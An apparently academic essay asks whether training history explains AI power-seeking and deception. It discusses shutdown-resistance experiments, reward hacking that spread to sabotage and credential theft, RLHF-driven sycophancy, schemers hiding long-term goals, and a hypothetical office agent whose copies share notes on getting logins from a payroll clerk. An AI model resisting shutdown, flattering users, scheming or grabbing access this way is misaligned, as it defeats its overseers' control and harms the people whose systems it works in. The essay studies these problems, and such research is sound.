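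In Thormann's counterexample, Mary's phone shows Tuesday when it is Monday. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar, and he laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. Mary hates being belittled, so she shows him the phone, and he believes her. John now has a false belief that serves Mary's goal of not being mocked, so Tarsney's and Dung's definitions both apply. But Mary has only made a mistake. In the AI version, a language model learns from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, which Thormann supposes is false. It tells a user this and links to a forum post as evidence. Thormann adds that neither Tarsney nor Dung meant to define strategic deception, so the example doesn't refute them, but it shows that their definitions can't easily be extended to that concept.

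Selected-effect definitions don't mention internal states either, so they are behavioral in Thormann's sense, but they pass this test. Mary intended John to know what day it was, and nobody selected her behavior for spreading falsehoods. Suppose training rewarded the model for backing up its answers with links because users found linked answers convincing. Links to true claims earned this reward too, and the habit would have developed even if every claim had been true. The habit's function is to convince people, and misleading them about the emoji is a side effect.

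The two approaches disagree about a system that believes its own falsehoods. Thormann allows that a chatbot trained to please might acquire the systematically false belief that all its users' ideas are brilliant. Suppose half the ideas are good and half are mediocre. Praise and honest appraisal earn the same reward for good ideas, but praise earns 0.60 more for mediocre ones. Praising everything then earns 0.30 more on average, and all of that advantage comes from false praise. On a selected-effect definition, there is a strong case for calling this deception, because training favored the praise only where it misled people. On Thormann's definition it is an error, because the chatbot believes what it says. Thormann's verdict is closer to how we judge people, but a user deciding whether to trust the praise should care more about how training produced it.

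Thormann's other criticisms do apply to selected-effect definitions. An opossum that feigns death out of fear may be acting on reflex, and researchers who study strategic deception in AI generally want to exclude such responses. Thormann excludes them by requiring *g-beliefs* and *g-desires*, simplified versions of beliefs and desires. Together, these must produce behavior that would bring about what the system g-desires if its g-beliefs were true. They must also be separable, so that changing either can change the behavior. A thermostat just qualifies, since its reading and target temperature can vary independently. An alarm call that always triggers the same flight doesn't, and neither does the office agent's request, which the agent makes regardless of what the job needs. A definition of *strategic* power-seeking built on Thormann's model would therefore exclude the office agent and include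 the planner.

Thormann argues that the distinction matters because a system with g-beliefs about its audience can adapt its deception to each person, which makes it more likely to succeed. Similarly, an agent that adapts its requests to each office will gain more access. The selected-effect definition doesn't distinguish adaptable agents from rigid ones unless we add Shea's requirement of robustness. Thormann also wants a definition to help interpretability researchers decide what to look for inside a model. With a selected-effect definition, they would mostly look at the training records, which they may not have.

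But Thormann relies on selection too. A g-belief can be false only if it has a function that it fails to perform, so Thormann reads "function" historically, as coming from training or a designer's intentions. Here selection acts one level higher, on the machinery of g-beliefs and g-desires, which training kept because it was useful. That machinery can then combine a new desire with a new belief that training never rewarded, so a definition with a historical element can include the planner.

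### Three meanings of "functional"

Several of these writers call their definitions functional but mean different things by the word, and confusing these meanings can make the writers seem to agree. For Artiga and Paternotte, a functional definition refers to what a trait was selected or intended to do. Two other uses of the word don't depend on a trait's history.

In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define deception by its effects on the receiver. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that is at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits the sender or could do so. They say that this avoids attributing intentions to the model, but it still attributes beliefs to it, because the receiver's belief has to differ from the sender's. That requirement would also keep Mary's mistake from counting as deception,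 since she and John end up believing the same thing.

Their way of distinguishing deception from hallucination, in which a model makes things up without any strategy, comes closer to the selected-effect sense. They look for false statements that become more likely when they are more useful to the system, that recur in similar situations and strengthen over time, and that measurably change what the receiver does. We would expect the first two features if training had selected the statements for their effects. An observer could find these features without training records, but they would be evidence of such a history, not proof.

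The other use refers to formal tests of belief and intention. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) keeps the traditional definition of deception but defines its mental terms by behavior. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect is its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been in place.

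Their example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits it, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. In one equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 points for defending but only 1 for retreating, because it would then be attacked. If the attacker were never going to attack, a weak defender would retreat and get 3 points. So it defends to prevent the attack, and it deceives the attacker, who acts as though the defender were strong.

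Ward and colleagues use two further examples to separate deception from error. A submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield doesn't deceive another submarine if noise garbles the message, because it didn't intend to cause a false belief. A tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99 percent accuracy and wrongly calls it in doesn't deceive the players, because the umpire believes the call.

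We can apply the same test of intention to power. An agent intends to gain access if it would have acted differently had it already had access. For the finished office agent, this is the earlier test with full permissions, which devalues access. But "would have acted differently" is ambiguous for a trained system. Players in the war game choose their own strategies to maximize their expected score, whereas training selected the office agent's behavior. If we instead ask how the agent would have acted had every folder been open throughout training, it does "intend" to gain access, and the test becomes a version of counterfactual training.

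## Checking the claim against experiments on trained models

The office agent's numbers are invented. For a published result on a real system to support a selected-effect claim about power, training must have rewarded the behavior, and the reason must have been the power it gained. The best evidence for the second condition is counterfactual training, in which someone removes that reason and trains again. Many results that people cite as evidence of power-seeking show only that the behavior occurs.

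### Locked boxes and ramps

The hide-and-seek agents that Carlsmith mentions come closest to meeting these conditions. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each step the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Agents lost points for straying too far from the arena but earned none for touching objects.

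After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes and lock them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in using a ramp. About 10 million games after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the game began. Much later the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box first.

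The hiders did much of this during a preparation phase, the first 40 percent of each game, when the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned any reward. So the reward that reinforced the locking must have come later, when the hiders stayed hidden. The hiders learned to lock the ramps only after the seekers had learned to use them, which suggests that locking earned reward because it kept the seekers from using the ramps.

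Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler arena where nobody could lock a ramp. There the hiders pulled the ramp into their room and then blocked the doors with boxes. The hiders still kept the ramp from the seekers, which is good evidence that training selected for that outcome and that locking was only a means to it.

Changing the reward changed what the agents took control of. In one variant, the seekers earned points only by collecting food, and the hiders lost as many points as the seekers gained. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, rather than building a large fort around the food as the researchers had expected. In another variant, the hiders could eat food while hidden, and the food kept reappearing somewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort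 around the whole square. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

So it is reasonable to say that locking the ramps has the selected-effect function of keeping them from the seekers. This is a narrow kind of power over opponents, because a locked ramp helps with hiding and not much else. The habit would also fail the breadth test, since each set of agents trained on one game. When the researchers moved the agents to five new tasks, such as locking boxes in an order they had to discover, the earlier training helped with three. They suspected that it helped because of what the agents had learned to notice, and that the agents' skills carried over poorly, so there is little sign of a general disposition to take control.

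A cleaner test would let either team open any lock, so that hiders could still lock things but would gain no control by doing so. The researchers tried giving each agent its own locks, which could make learning much slower, but those locks still kept the seekers out.

### One language model at sixteen stages of training

Language models are harder to study in this way because their training covers so many tasks. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as survival or resources, which help with almost any other goal. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks of six kinds, including evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behavior. They compared models that had gone through different kinds of reinforcement learning. Such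 models usually also differ in other ways, such as size and training text, so a difference in scores doesn't show what caused it.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by following one model through its training. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 successive released versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model learned first from written examples, then from pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally by reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, which an automatic check gives for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In one task, the model has to organize a climate conference that influential skeptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks whether it would consider subtle ways of managing them. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer for signs of instrumental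 goals.

| Stage of training | Tasks showing instrumental goals (of 76) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After written examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference pairs | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate for a larger model in the same family fell from 35.5 percent after written examples to 22.4 percent at the end, though the researchers didn't test the versions in between. They advise caution about the exact rates. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69 percent of answers on average and only 55 percent at the peak. The final fall is better supported because the judges agreed most there.

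Neither the rise nor the fall is evidence that training selected anything for power. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a check for correct mathematics or code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. A model doesn't gain access, money or influence by solving an equation, so the first condition fails. More than 60 percent of the rise to the peak also came before reinforcement learning started. The answers came along with something else that training rewarded, and they may have become more common because the model grew more willing to play along with the scenario.

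The benchmark also measures what a model writes about an imaginary situation. The researchers note that a lower score could mean that the model reasons less about instrumental goals or only that it is less likely to express such reasoning. Azarm and colleagues tested what models do when they control a computer and found little power-seeking. Their test detected power-seeking in every model they had explicitly prompted to seek power, so it probably wasn't missing obvious cases. But they too studied finished models, and a low rate of power-seeking in a finished model doesn't show what training rewarded.

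### Carrying on after an instruction to stop

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about why some language models interfered with an impending shutdown and kept working. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered in up to 97 percent of trials despite explicit instructions not to.

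Palisade Research, which ran these experiments, suspects that training is responsible. Its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* says that models try many strategies in training and learn to get around obstacles to their objectives. Its *Help keep AI under human control* describes a related hypothesis, that reinforcement learning makes models pursue goals more relentlessly, even past obstacles that people want them to respect.

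A team at Google DeepMind blamed unclear instructions instead. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they explain that the models were told both to finish some math problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't tell which mattered more. When the team warned Gemini 2.5 Pro to allow a shutdown but didn't rank the two instructions, it complied at once in 84 percent of 1,000 trials. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000. It did so even when they also told it that a newer model would replace it. Palisade's own clearer wording worked less well. The DeepMind team confirmed this and took it as further evidence that the results depend heavily on wording.

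The two explanations give the same act different functions. If Palisade is right, the interference comes from a habit of getting past obstacles, which training kept because it helped models finish more tasks. The habit is then performing its function, with the shutdown as a new obstacle. If the DeepMind team is right, the interference comes from a habit of doing what the user asks, which training kept because it earned reward. That habit has failed to perform its function here, since the user wanted the model to stop. A developer who accepts the first explanation should change the training tasks, while one who accepts the second can start by writing clearer instructions.

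Neither explanation implies that the function of interfering with shutdown is to stay switched on. Schlatter and colleagues describe models that interfere in order to complete a task, and the DeepMind team found that all three models they tested always complied when the instruction to stop came after the task was done. Survival could be the function only if models had earned reward in training by avoiding shutdown, and neither group reports that they did. Palisade's explanation does allow a weaker claim about power, because some obstacles are locked folders or missing permissions, and a model that gets past them gains access.

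Changing the instructions can't show which of the two explanations is right. Training may have reinforced both a habit of getting past obstacles and a habit of obeying clear orders, and the second may override the first whenever the order is clear enough. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly suggests that a model may see that avoiding shutdown is useful but give more weight to explicit instructions.

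Ambiguity also doesn't explain why the models so often resolved their uncertainty by carrying on. The DeepMind team partly explains this by reporting that, in a third of the trials in which Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89 percent among the smaller number of refusals after an advance warning. But training might itself produce a tendency to treat an order to stop as a puzzle, if the training tasks include many puzzles.

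The direct test would be to train two copies of a model on tasks with obstacles, rewarding one copy for getting past them and the other for stopping and reporting them. If Palisade is right, the first copy should interfere with shutdown more often when both get the same unclear instructions about it. In the work described here, both sides compared finished models and varied what they told the models, so the training explanation remains a plausible guess. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* gives it some indirect support, reporting experiments in which models learned to exploit loopholes in their training tasks although the reward function was correct.

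### Whether flattery is for influence

Sycophancy is easier to analyze, because researchers have worked out an account of why training increases it. In an interview for Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the researcher Victoria Krakovna said that sycophancy could count as a form of power-seeking, since a model builds influence with users by agreeing with them. She called this debatable and said the behavior was probably a heuristic that training had "just somehow reinforced", not intentional power-seeking. Hadshar thinks models are more likely imitating their training text. Krakovna's suggestion is close to a selected-effect claim, but whether it is one depends on which of the heuristic's effects led training to reinforce it.

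Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models trained on human preferences. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward function *r* to their choices, and train the model to score highly on it without drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by

e^(β*r*) / *Z*,

where β measures how hard training pushes toward reward and *Z* keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then the rate of agreement changes by

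Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*.

This is the selection term of the Price equation, with e^(β*r*)/*Z* as the relative fitness of each answer. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 40 percent of the time, agreeing always earns 0.5 more than correcting the user, and β is 2. Agreement is then e ≈ 2.72 times as fit as correction, *Z* is 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 = 1.69, and the rate of agreement rises to 1.09 / 1.69, or about 64 percent. If the original model had never agreed with the false belief, the covariance would be zero and the rate of agreement would stay at zero.

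According to Shapira and colleagues, this pressure amplifies a bias already in the reward, which comes from people preferring answers that take their side. They found that this reward bias was common and that it caused the model's behavior to drift in every configuration they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it.

On this account, the function of sycophancy is to agree with people, or perhaps to please them. Influence is not part of the function, because the rater only compares two answers and picks one. If we counted the rater's choice as a kind of influence, then influence would be the function of every answer that people preferred, including the honest ones.

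Training on whole conversations could still select flattery for the trust it wins. A developer could test this by having the later answers rated by someone who hasn't seen the earlier flattery. If early flattery spread just as fast as with a single rater, influence wasn't the reason for it. If it spread more slowly, Krakovna's suggestion would be right about part of the habit. Penalizing agreement can't test this, because it lowers the reward for agreeing whether or not influence is the reason agreement is rewarded.

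### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a study that trains a language model twice on the same tasks, once where gaining resources leads to reward and once where it doesn't. There also doesn't seem to be a study that rewards a language model directly for acquiring resources and then looks at what else it does. Alparslan and colleagues suggest comparing different designs of the automatic check, but leave that to future work. Experiments on cheating come closer because they change what training rewards. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks and later stole credentials in simulated tests. That model was rewarded for cheating, though, and any access it gained may have been incidental.

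The experiment wouldn't need a very large model. The company with the office agent could run the experiment on its own jobs, but would need far more than 76 test tasks. With 76, a single answer moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval around OLMo's peak of 46 percent runs from 34 to 58.

AI companies may already have some of the data. After its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said that it was renewing its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behavior. Comparing models trained before and after such a change would not be enough to show whether the behavior depended on those environments, because Anthropic is also expanding its alignment training and either change could cause an improvement. To separate the two effects, the company would have to train a model with the environments removed and everything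 else the same, and then check which of the removed environments had rewarded gaining access.

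## Predicting what the system does after training

The company now wants to sell its office agent to other firms. Suppose its experiments have shown that training kept the request for access because the request brought access, so gaining access is the request's function. But the buyers want to know what the agent will do in their offices, where the administrators, permissions and jobs may all be different.

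### Normal conditions

A trait gets its function from what earlier instances of it did. Millikan uses the term *Normal* conditions for the circumstances in which those instances performed the function when selection favored the trait, and which help explain how they performed it. For the office agent's request, these conditions include an administrator who reads messages, can change permissions and is inclined to agree.

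Normal conditions needn't be the usual ones. If most buyers handle permissions through a web form, the agent's messages will usually fail, but the Normal conditions for the request are still those of the training jobs. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes on her theory of mental representation, gives a related reason not to rely on what is statistically normal. A red face may come from sunburn, exertion, heat or embarrassment, so its usual causes are too varied to determine what it is a sign of.

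In an office much like the ones in training, we can expect the request to do what it did before. In other settings, its function is a poor guide to what the system will do, because many different mechanisms could have performed that function under Normal conditions. Sea turtle hatchlings, for example, find the water at night by crawling toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on an undeveloped beach is over the sea. If we knew only that the function of the crawling is to reach the sea, we would expect hatchlings on a beach lined with hotels to head for the water, but many of them crawl toward the lights. To predict that, we would need to know that they steer by brightness.

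Suppose a buyer's administrator refuses the agent's request for access, which hardly ever happened in training. One agent might carry on without access, another might ask ten more times, and a third might search old emails for a password. All three could have learned to make the request through the same training, and in all three its function is to gain access. Defenders of historical theories can accept this because, as Roloff explains, Millikan doesn't think that having a proper function consists in having a certain disposition. But buyers need to know how the agent is disposed to respond to a refusal.

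### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, published the *behavioral selection model*, a method for predicting an AI's behavior from its training. It builds on a diagram by a colleague, Buck Shlegeris. Like the selected-effects theory, it explains why a trait was kept in terms of the trait's past effects, but here the traits are the processes inside the network that produce behavior.

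The unit of selection is a *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside the AI that affects its behavior. Mallen's example is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when it sees some nearby. A pattern has *influence* to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

One way to put a number on influence is to disable the pattern and measure how much the AI's choices change. If *p* gives the probability of each action with the pattern in place and *q* gives it with the pattern disabled, the usual measure of the difference is

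Σ *q*(*a*) ln(*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*)),

which is zero when nothing changes. Suppose the office agent opens 98 percent of jobs with a request, and disabling one pattern lowers that to 10 percent. The pattern's influence on how the agent opens a job is then 0.10 ln(0.10 / 0.98) + 0.90 ln(0.90 / 0.02), or about 3.2. If disabling a different pattern lowers the rate only to 90 percent, that pattern's influence is about 0.08.

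The next step is to draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Mallen's graph is for a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from another model. For the office agent, leaving out the grader that favors cautious behavior, the graph would be roughly

request → permission → open folder → finished job → reward → influence after training → long-run effects.

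Patterns whose actions are rewarded gain influence after training because the algorithm strengthens whatever produced those actions. To find out how strongly training selects a pattern, we work out which actions it would produce and trace how much those actions add to its own influence.

Mallen uses "motivation" for any pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some result X, without assuming that anything in the network looks like a human desire. This allows a shortcut, because we can find X on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would also lead to the pattern being selected. Mallen summarizes this as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for."

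Training strengthens a motivation to bring about X only if X stays correlated with reward when the AI tries to bring it about. Suppose an AI is motivated to make the company's log file record a high reward. If it can edit the log without changing the reward that the training algorithm uses, editing the log won't strengthen the motivation. If it can only get a high number into the log by finishing the job, training will strengthen the motivation. So the same motivation can grow stronger in one set of jobs and die out in another, depending on what the AI is able to do.

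### Three kinds of motivation

Mallen describes three kinds of motivation that training would favor as strongly as possible if the graph were complete.

*Fitness-seekers* pursue their own selection, or something just before it on the graph, such as reward. *Schemers* pursue something that comes after their selection. For example, a schemer might want as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and so want to get through training with its influence intact in order to have the power to make them. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motivations, such as passing the tests in one kind of job and pleasing the grader in another, which together earn as much reward as a single general motivation.

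Ideal versions of all three would behave the same during training, because they would all do whatever earned the most reward. The table shows how they might differ in the office agent.

| | What it is after | In training | After the company stops training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Passing the check | Asks for access | Probably acts as though someone might still be checking |
| Schemer | Lasting control of the firm's computer systems | Asks for access | Keeps the access and looks for more when nobody will notice |
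| Kludge | Asking first, finishing the job and tidying up, each as a separate habit | Asks for access | Mostly carries on as before |

Training kept the request in all three cases because access led to reward, so the request has the same selected-effect function in each and would meet the selected-effect definition of power-seeking to the same degree. This history determines the request's function but not the agent's motivation, and only the schemer would worry a buyer very much.

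The fitness-seeker's entry is vague because researchers don't know what such a system would do once there was no reward to seek. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) also distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker. One wants reward over the current *episode*, the actions that a single reward covers. Another wants only the total discounted reward that follows its current action. When a task has one reward at the end, these two behave identically in training. A third kind, an *influence-seeker*, wants to keep affecting the AI's behavior and will give up reward to do so.

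Developers could try to tell reward-seekers from influence-seekers with an "honest test," in which they truthfully offer the AI control of its own reward in a sealed-off copy of the training system. A reward-seeker that believed the offer should turn its reward up to the maximum, but an influence-seeker should refuse because the developers might not deploy it if it accepted. If the developers responded by training away reward-seeking, they might be left with influence-seekers that can pass the test.

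The length of an episode matters too. An agent that wants reward for a single office job is unlikely to be able to take over the company in time for that to help, but one that treats its whole deployment as one episode has much longer.

Mallen points out in a footnote that power can appear in two places on the graph. Gathering resources within a job comes before reward and helps cause it. Long-term power comes after selection, as something a pattern might gain by surviving training. The selected-effects account applies only to the first kind, since an effect can explain why training kept a habit only if it led to reward. Much of the fear about AI power-seeking concerns the second kind, which never caused any reward. A schemer's desire for long-term power could survive training because it led to good behavior there, even if no rewarded action gained that power.

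### The odds before training

If several motivations would earn the same reward, reward can't explain why a network ends up with one of them rather than another. Mallen compares this to *Bayesian inference*, a way of updating beliefs in which the result depends on both the starting odds and the evidence. Here the starting odds come from everything other than reward, including what pretraining made common and which motivations are simple for a network to store. The starting odds also matter because training stops well short of the optimum. Many current models probably never discovered some ways of cheating that would have earned reward, so training could not reinforce them.

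One counting argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to behave well in training, while only a few motivations aim at reward itself. A commenter on Mallen's post objected that such arguments are invalid unless they are grounded in how neural networks learn.

The objection is right. Suppose that before reinforcement learning a network has a 90 percent chance of developing a kludge, a 9 percent chance of developing a fitness-seeker and a 1 percent chance of developing a schemer, and that all three would earn the same reward. Reward then gives us no reason to change these odds. Nor does the fact that a schemer could have any of a thousand long-term goals, since those goals would share the same 1 percent. Counting possible goals would be informative only if each were about equally likely, which depends on the network and its training text.

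### Goals that fit the training

The same difficulty affects a theorem about agents in unfamiliar situations from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). The paper assumes that training gives an agent a goal, and represents that goal by assigning each state of the world a number for how much the agent favors it. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal for which the agent's behavior in training would have been the best possible.

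Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" belong to the set. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or go on to places it never visited in training. Training doesn't constrain how much it favors shutdown or any of those places, so we can swap their rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. The agent is rewarded once for shutting down, but it can stay somewhere else and be rewarded repeatedly. If each later reward counts for 0.9 times the one before, staying in one place forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times a single reward. If the agent can reach three such places, a goal that makes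 shutting down the best choice must favor shutdown at least 10 times as much as any of them. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the three gives a goal under which the agent should keep going.

Each goal that favors shutdown can therefore be matched with three different goals that don't, so at least three-quarters of the goals in any such group don't favor shutdown. For *n* places, the proportion is at least *n* / (*n* + 1). It can be much higher. If all four numbers in the example were independent random draws between 0 and 1, the agent should prefer shutdown for only 1 goal in 4,000.

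To turn this into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the set. This repeats the counting argument with equal odds as an explicit assumption, which they list among those that need further work. They also assume that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. That fits CoinRun better than it fits an agent moving to another office, where most of the files, messages and tasks will look familiar.

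The training-compatible goal set is still useful for judging claims about function. Only the coin earned reward, so on Sober's distinction, training selected for reaching the coin, and running to the end of the level came with it. Someone who correctly identified that function would have predicted the wrong behavior once the coin moved.

### Cheating that spread

A model is *reward hacking* when it earns reward by exploiting flaws in its tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on reward hacking, a language model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research. The function of the cheating was to pass tests, and from that alone we would have predicted more cheating on tests. The persona selection model is one explanation for why the misbehavior spread further.

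According to Mallen, the model was still inclined to cheat in coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation. Training can therefore leave a network with different motivations in different settings. A buyer who interviewed such a model would learn little about how it would behave with access to the buyer's code. Cheating in coding tasks likewise reveals little about how a model would behave elsewhere, since the model might have a general desire for reward or only a collection of tricks for coding tests. In a later clarification, Mallen complains that people often treat cheating as one problem without asking which motivation produces it. A competent reward-seeker could look for new ways to get reward as its opportunities grew, which a model with only a collection of tricks is unlikely to do.

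### Reflection, culture and changes after deployment

Mallen's 2026 clarification also concedes that the original model leaves out an AI's ability to think about what it wants and change its mind, which may be the main cause of AI motivations. The model also omits culture. Evolution gave people a concern for status, but whether they seek it through academic titles or followers on social media depends on their culture. Mallen expects something similar among AI systems once they can work coherently for long periods, keep memories and communicate with one another.

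According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an AI whose motivations are largely benign at first can develop dangerous ones while it is in use, without further training, and this is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future.

Suppose the copies of the office agent at one firm share a file of notes. One copy writes that when the administrator refuses access, the payroll clerk will usually share a login. Other copies read the note, finish more jobs and pass the advice on in notes of their own, while less useful notes drop out of the file. After a month, most copies go straight to the payroll clerk, although nobody has changed their weights.

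Selected-effects theorists can handle this case fairly well. The surviving notes are copies of earlier notes and exist because the earlier ones got agents into folders, so they meet Millikan's definition at least as clearly as the original request does. They therefore have the function of gaining access, which they acquired after training ended. But this explanation comes after the fact, and a buyer who had studied only the training record wouldn't have predicted the new function.

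### What the history can still predict

A defender of the selected-effects account might say that we have considered too little of the training history. According to *Shaping the Exploration of the Motivation Space*, it matters which motivations are active when the model earns its reward, because training may strengthen them along with the words the model produces. The paper defines motivations as high-level features in the network that lie between the model's inputs and its choice of words. If one office agent asks for access while reasoning about how to do careful work, and another while reasoning about how to get control, the same reward could strengthen carefulness in the first and ambition in the second.

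This is a good reply, and it means that a full enough history might identify the motivation. But that history would have to record what was happening inside the network each time it earned a reward. The function claim requires only that access led to reward and that reward made requests more common, so we can know it is true without knowing the rest of that history.

Mallen argues that whenever an AI meets a new kind of task for which it has no habit ready, but can work out what would earn reward, training strengthens its more general motivations. A habit reinforced in many settings is therefore less likely to be a narrow trick. Unfortunately, these general motivations include reward-seeking and scheming, so reinforcement in many settings may be a reason for more concern about deployment.

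Normal conditions help the company decide what to test, even though the function doesn't predict what the agent will do. The company can list the conditions under which the request worked and check which of them a buyer's office lacks, because its evidence doesn't cover how the agent behaves without them. If the training administrators nearly always agreed, the company should test the agent with administrators who refuse. If access always ended with the job, it should test what the agent does with access that doesn't expire.

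### Whether AI needs a history like ours

The skeptics who trace human power-seeking to evolution argue that AI systems won't seek power because they have no history of being selected for gaining it.

Carlsmith mainly replies, as before, that a capable planner will see that power is useful, whatever the planner's history. He adds that this matters most when power is easy to get. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is too small, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar check. He also notes that some ways of training AI, such as making many agents compete, resemble evolution.

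Carlsmith takes a stronger version of the objection more seriously. No one guided human evolution to produce people who didn't seek power, whereas developers can train AI systems not to seek it. He thinks this might work, but worries that training would have to produce a system that understands how power would help it and consistently ignores the fact.

The skeptics' premise is also partly false. The office agent has a history in which gaining a kind of power led to reward, and any developer who trains agents in settings where resources help may be giving them a similar history. Developers can check whether an AI system shares that part of our history by examining its training tasks.

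In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches an argument that doesn't refer to goals or planning. If a system has brought about some result in a wide range of circumstances, and we expect this ability to carry over to new circumstances in which gaining power would help bring about that result, then we should expect the system to gain power there. As he says, the argument depends mostly on the ability carrying over, and Normal conditions give us reason to question that step. He adds that the argument is weaker if training penalized the power-seeking that developers could see.

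Thorstad thinks the argument from usefulness is too weak to support predictions of catastrophe. An AI system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning it had a goal its makers didn't want, but it wouldn't disempower anyone to get them to drink it. He grants that training often produces unintended goals, as when one simple agent learned to collect keys for their own sake instead of using them to open chests. But he doubts that such errors grow into a willingness to sacrifice humanity as systems become more capable and train on more varied tasks.

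As an illustration, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model needn't interpret a badly worded goal in a foolishly literal way. But the exchange is weak evidence about how a model would act as an agent, because Anthropic's model behaved well in conversation and cheated when it was writing code.

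Thorstad's criticism of the formal theorems is more convincing. Turner and colleagues showed that keeping options open is better than shutting down under most reward functions. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either we can prevent AI systems from resisting shutdown by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the different ways of counting sheep are much the same. In the second case, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

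His other main point is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose an agent values shutting down at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. It doesn't follow that the agent could easily have turned out to avoid shutdown just because most ways of shuffling those numbers would make it do so. Similarly, a kind person isn't lucky to be kind just because there are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street. The same objection applies to Krakovna and Kramar's random choice among goals, although their theorem at least limits the choice to goals consistent with what the agent did in training.

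None of this affects the office agent's request, because its history doesn't rely on usefulness alone. But Thorstad's point about degree still applies, since a habit that spread because it opened folders gives us no reason to expect the agent to seek control of the company, much less of humanity.

Tarsney takes a position between Carlsmith's and Thorstad's. He thinks the claim that power helps with most goals has some truth but might predict little, because in many possible situations an agent's options can't all be ranked by how much power they give. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Training history is least informative about these same agents, since no ordinary training job will have rewarded a system for taking control of nearly everything.
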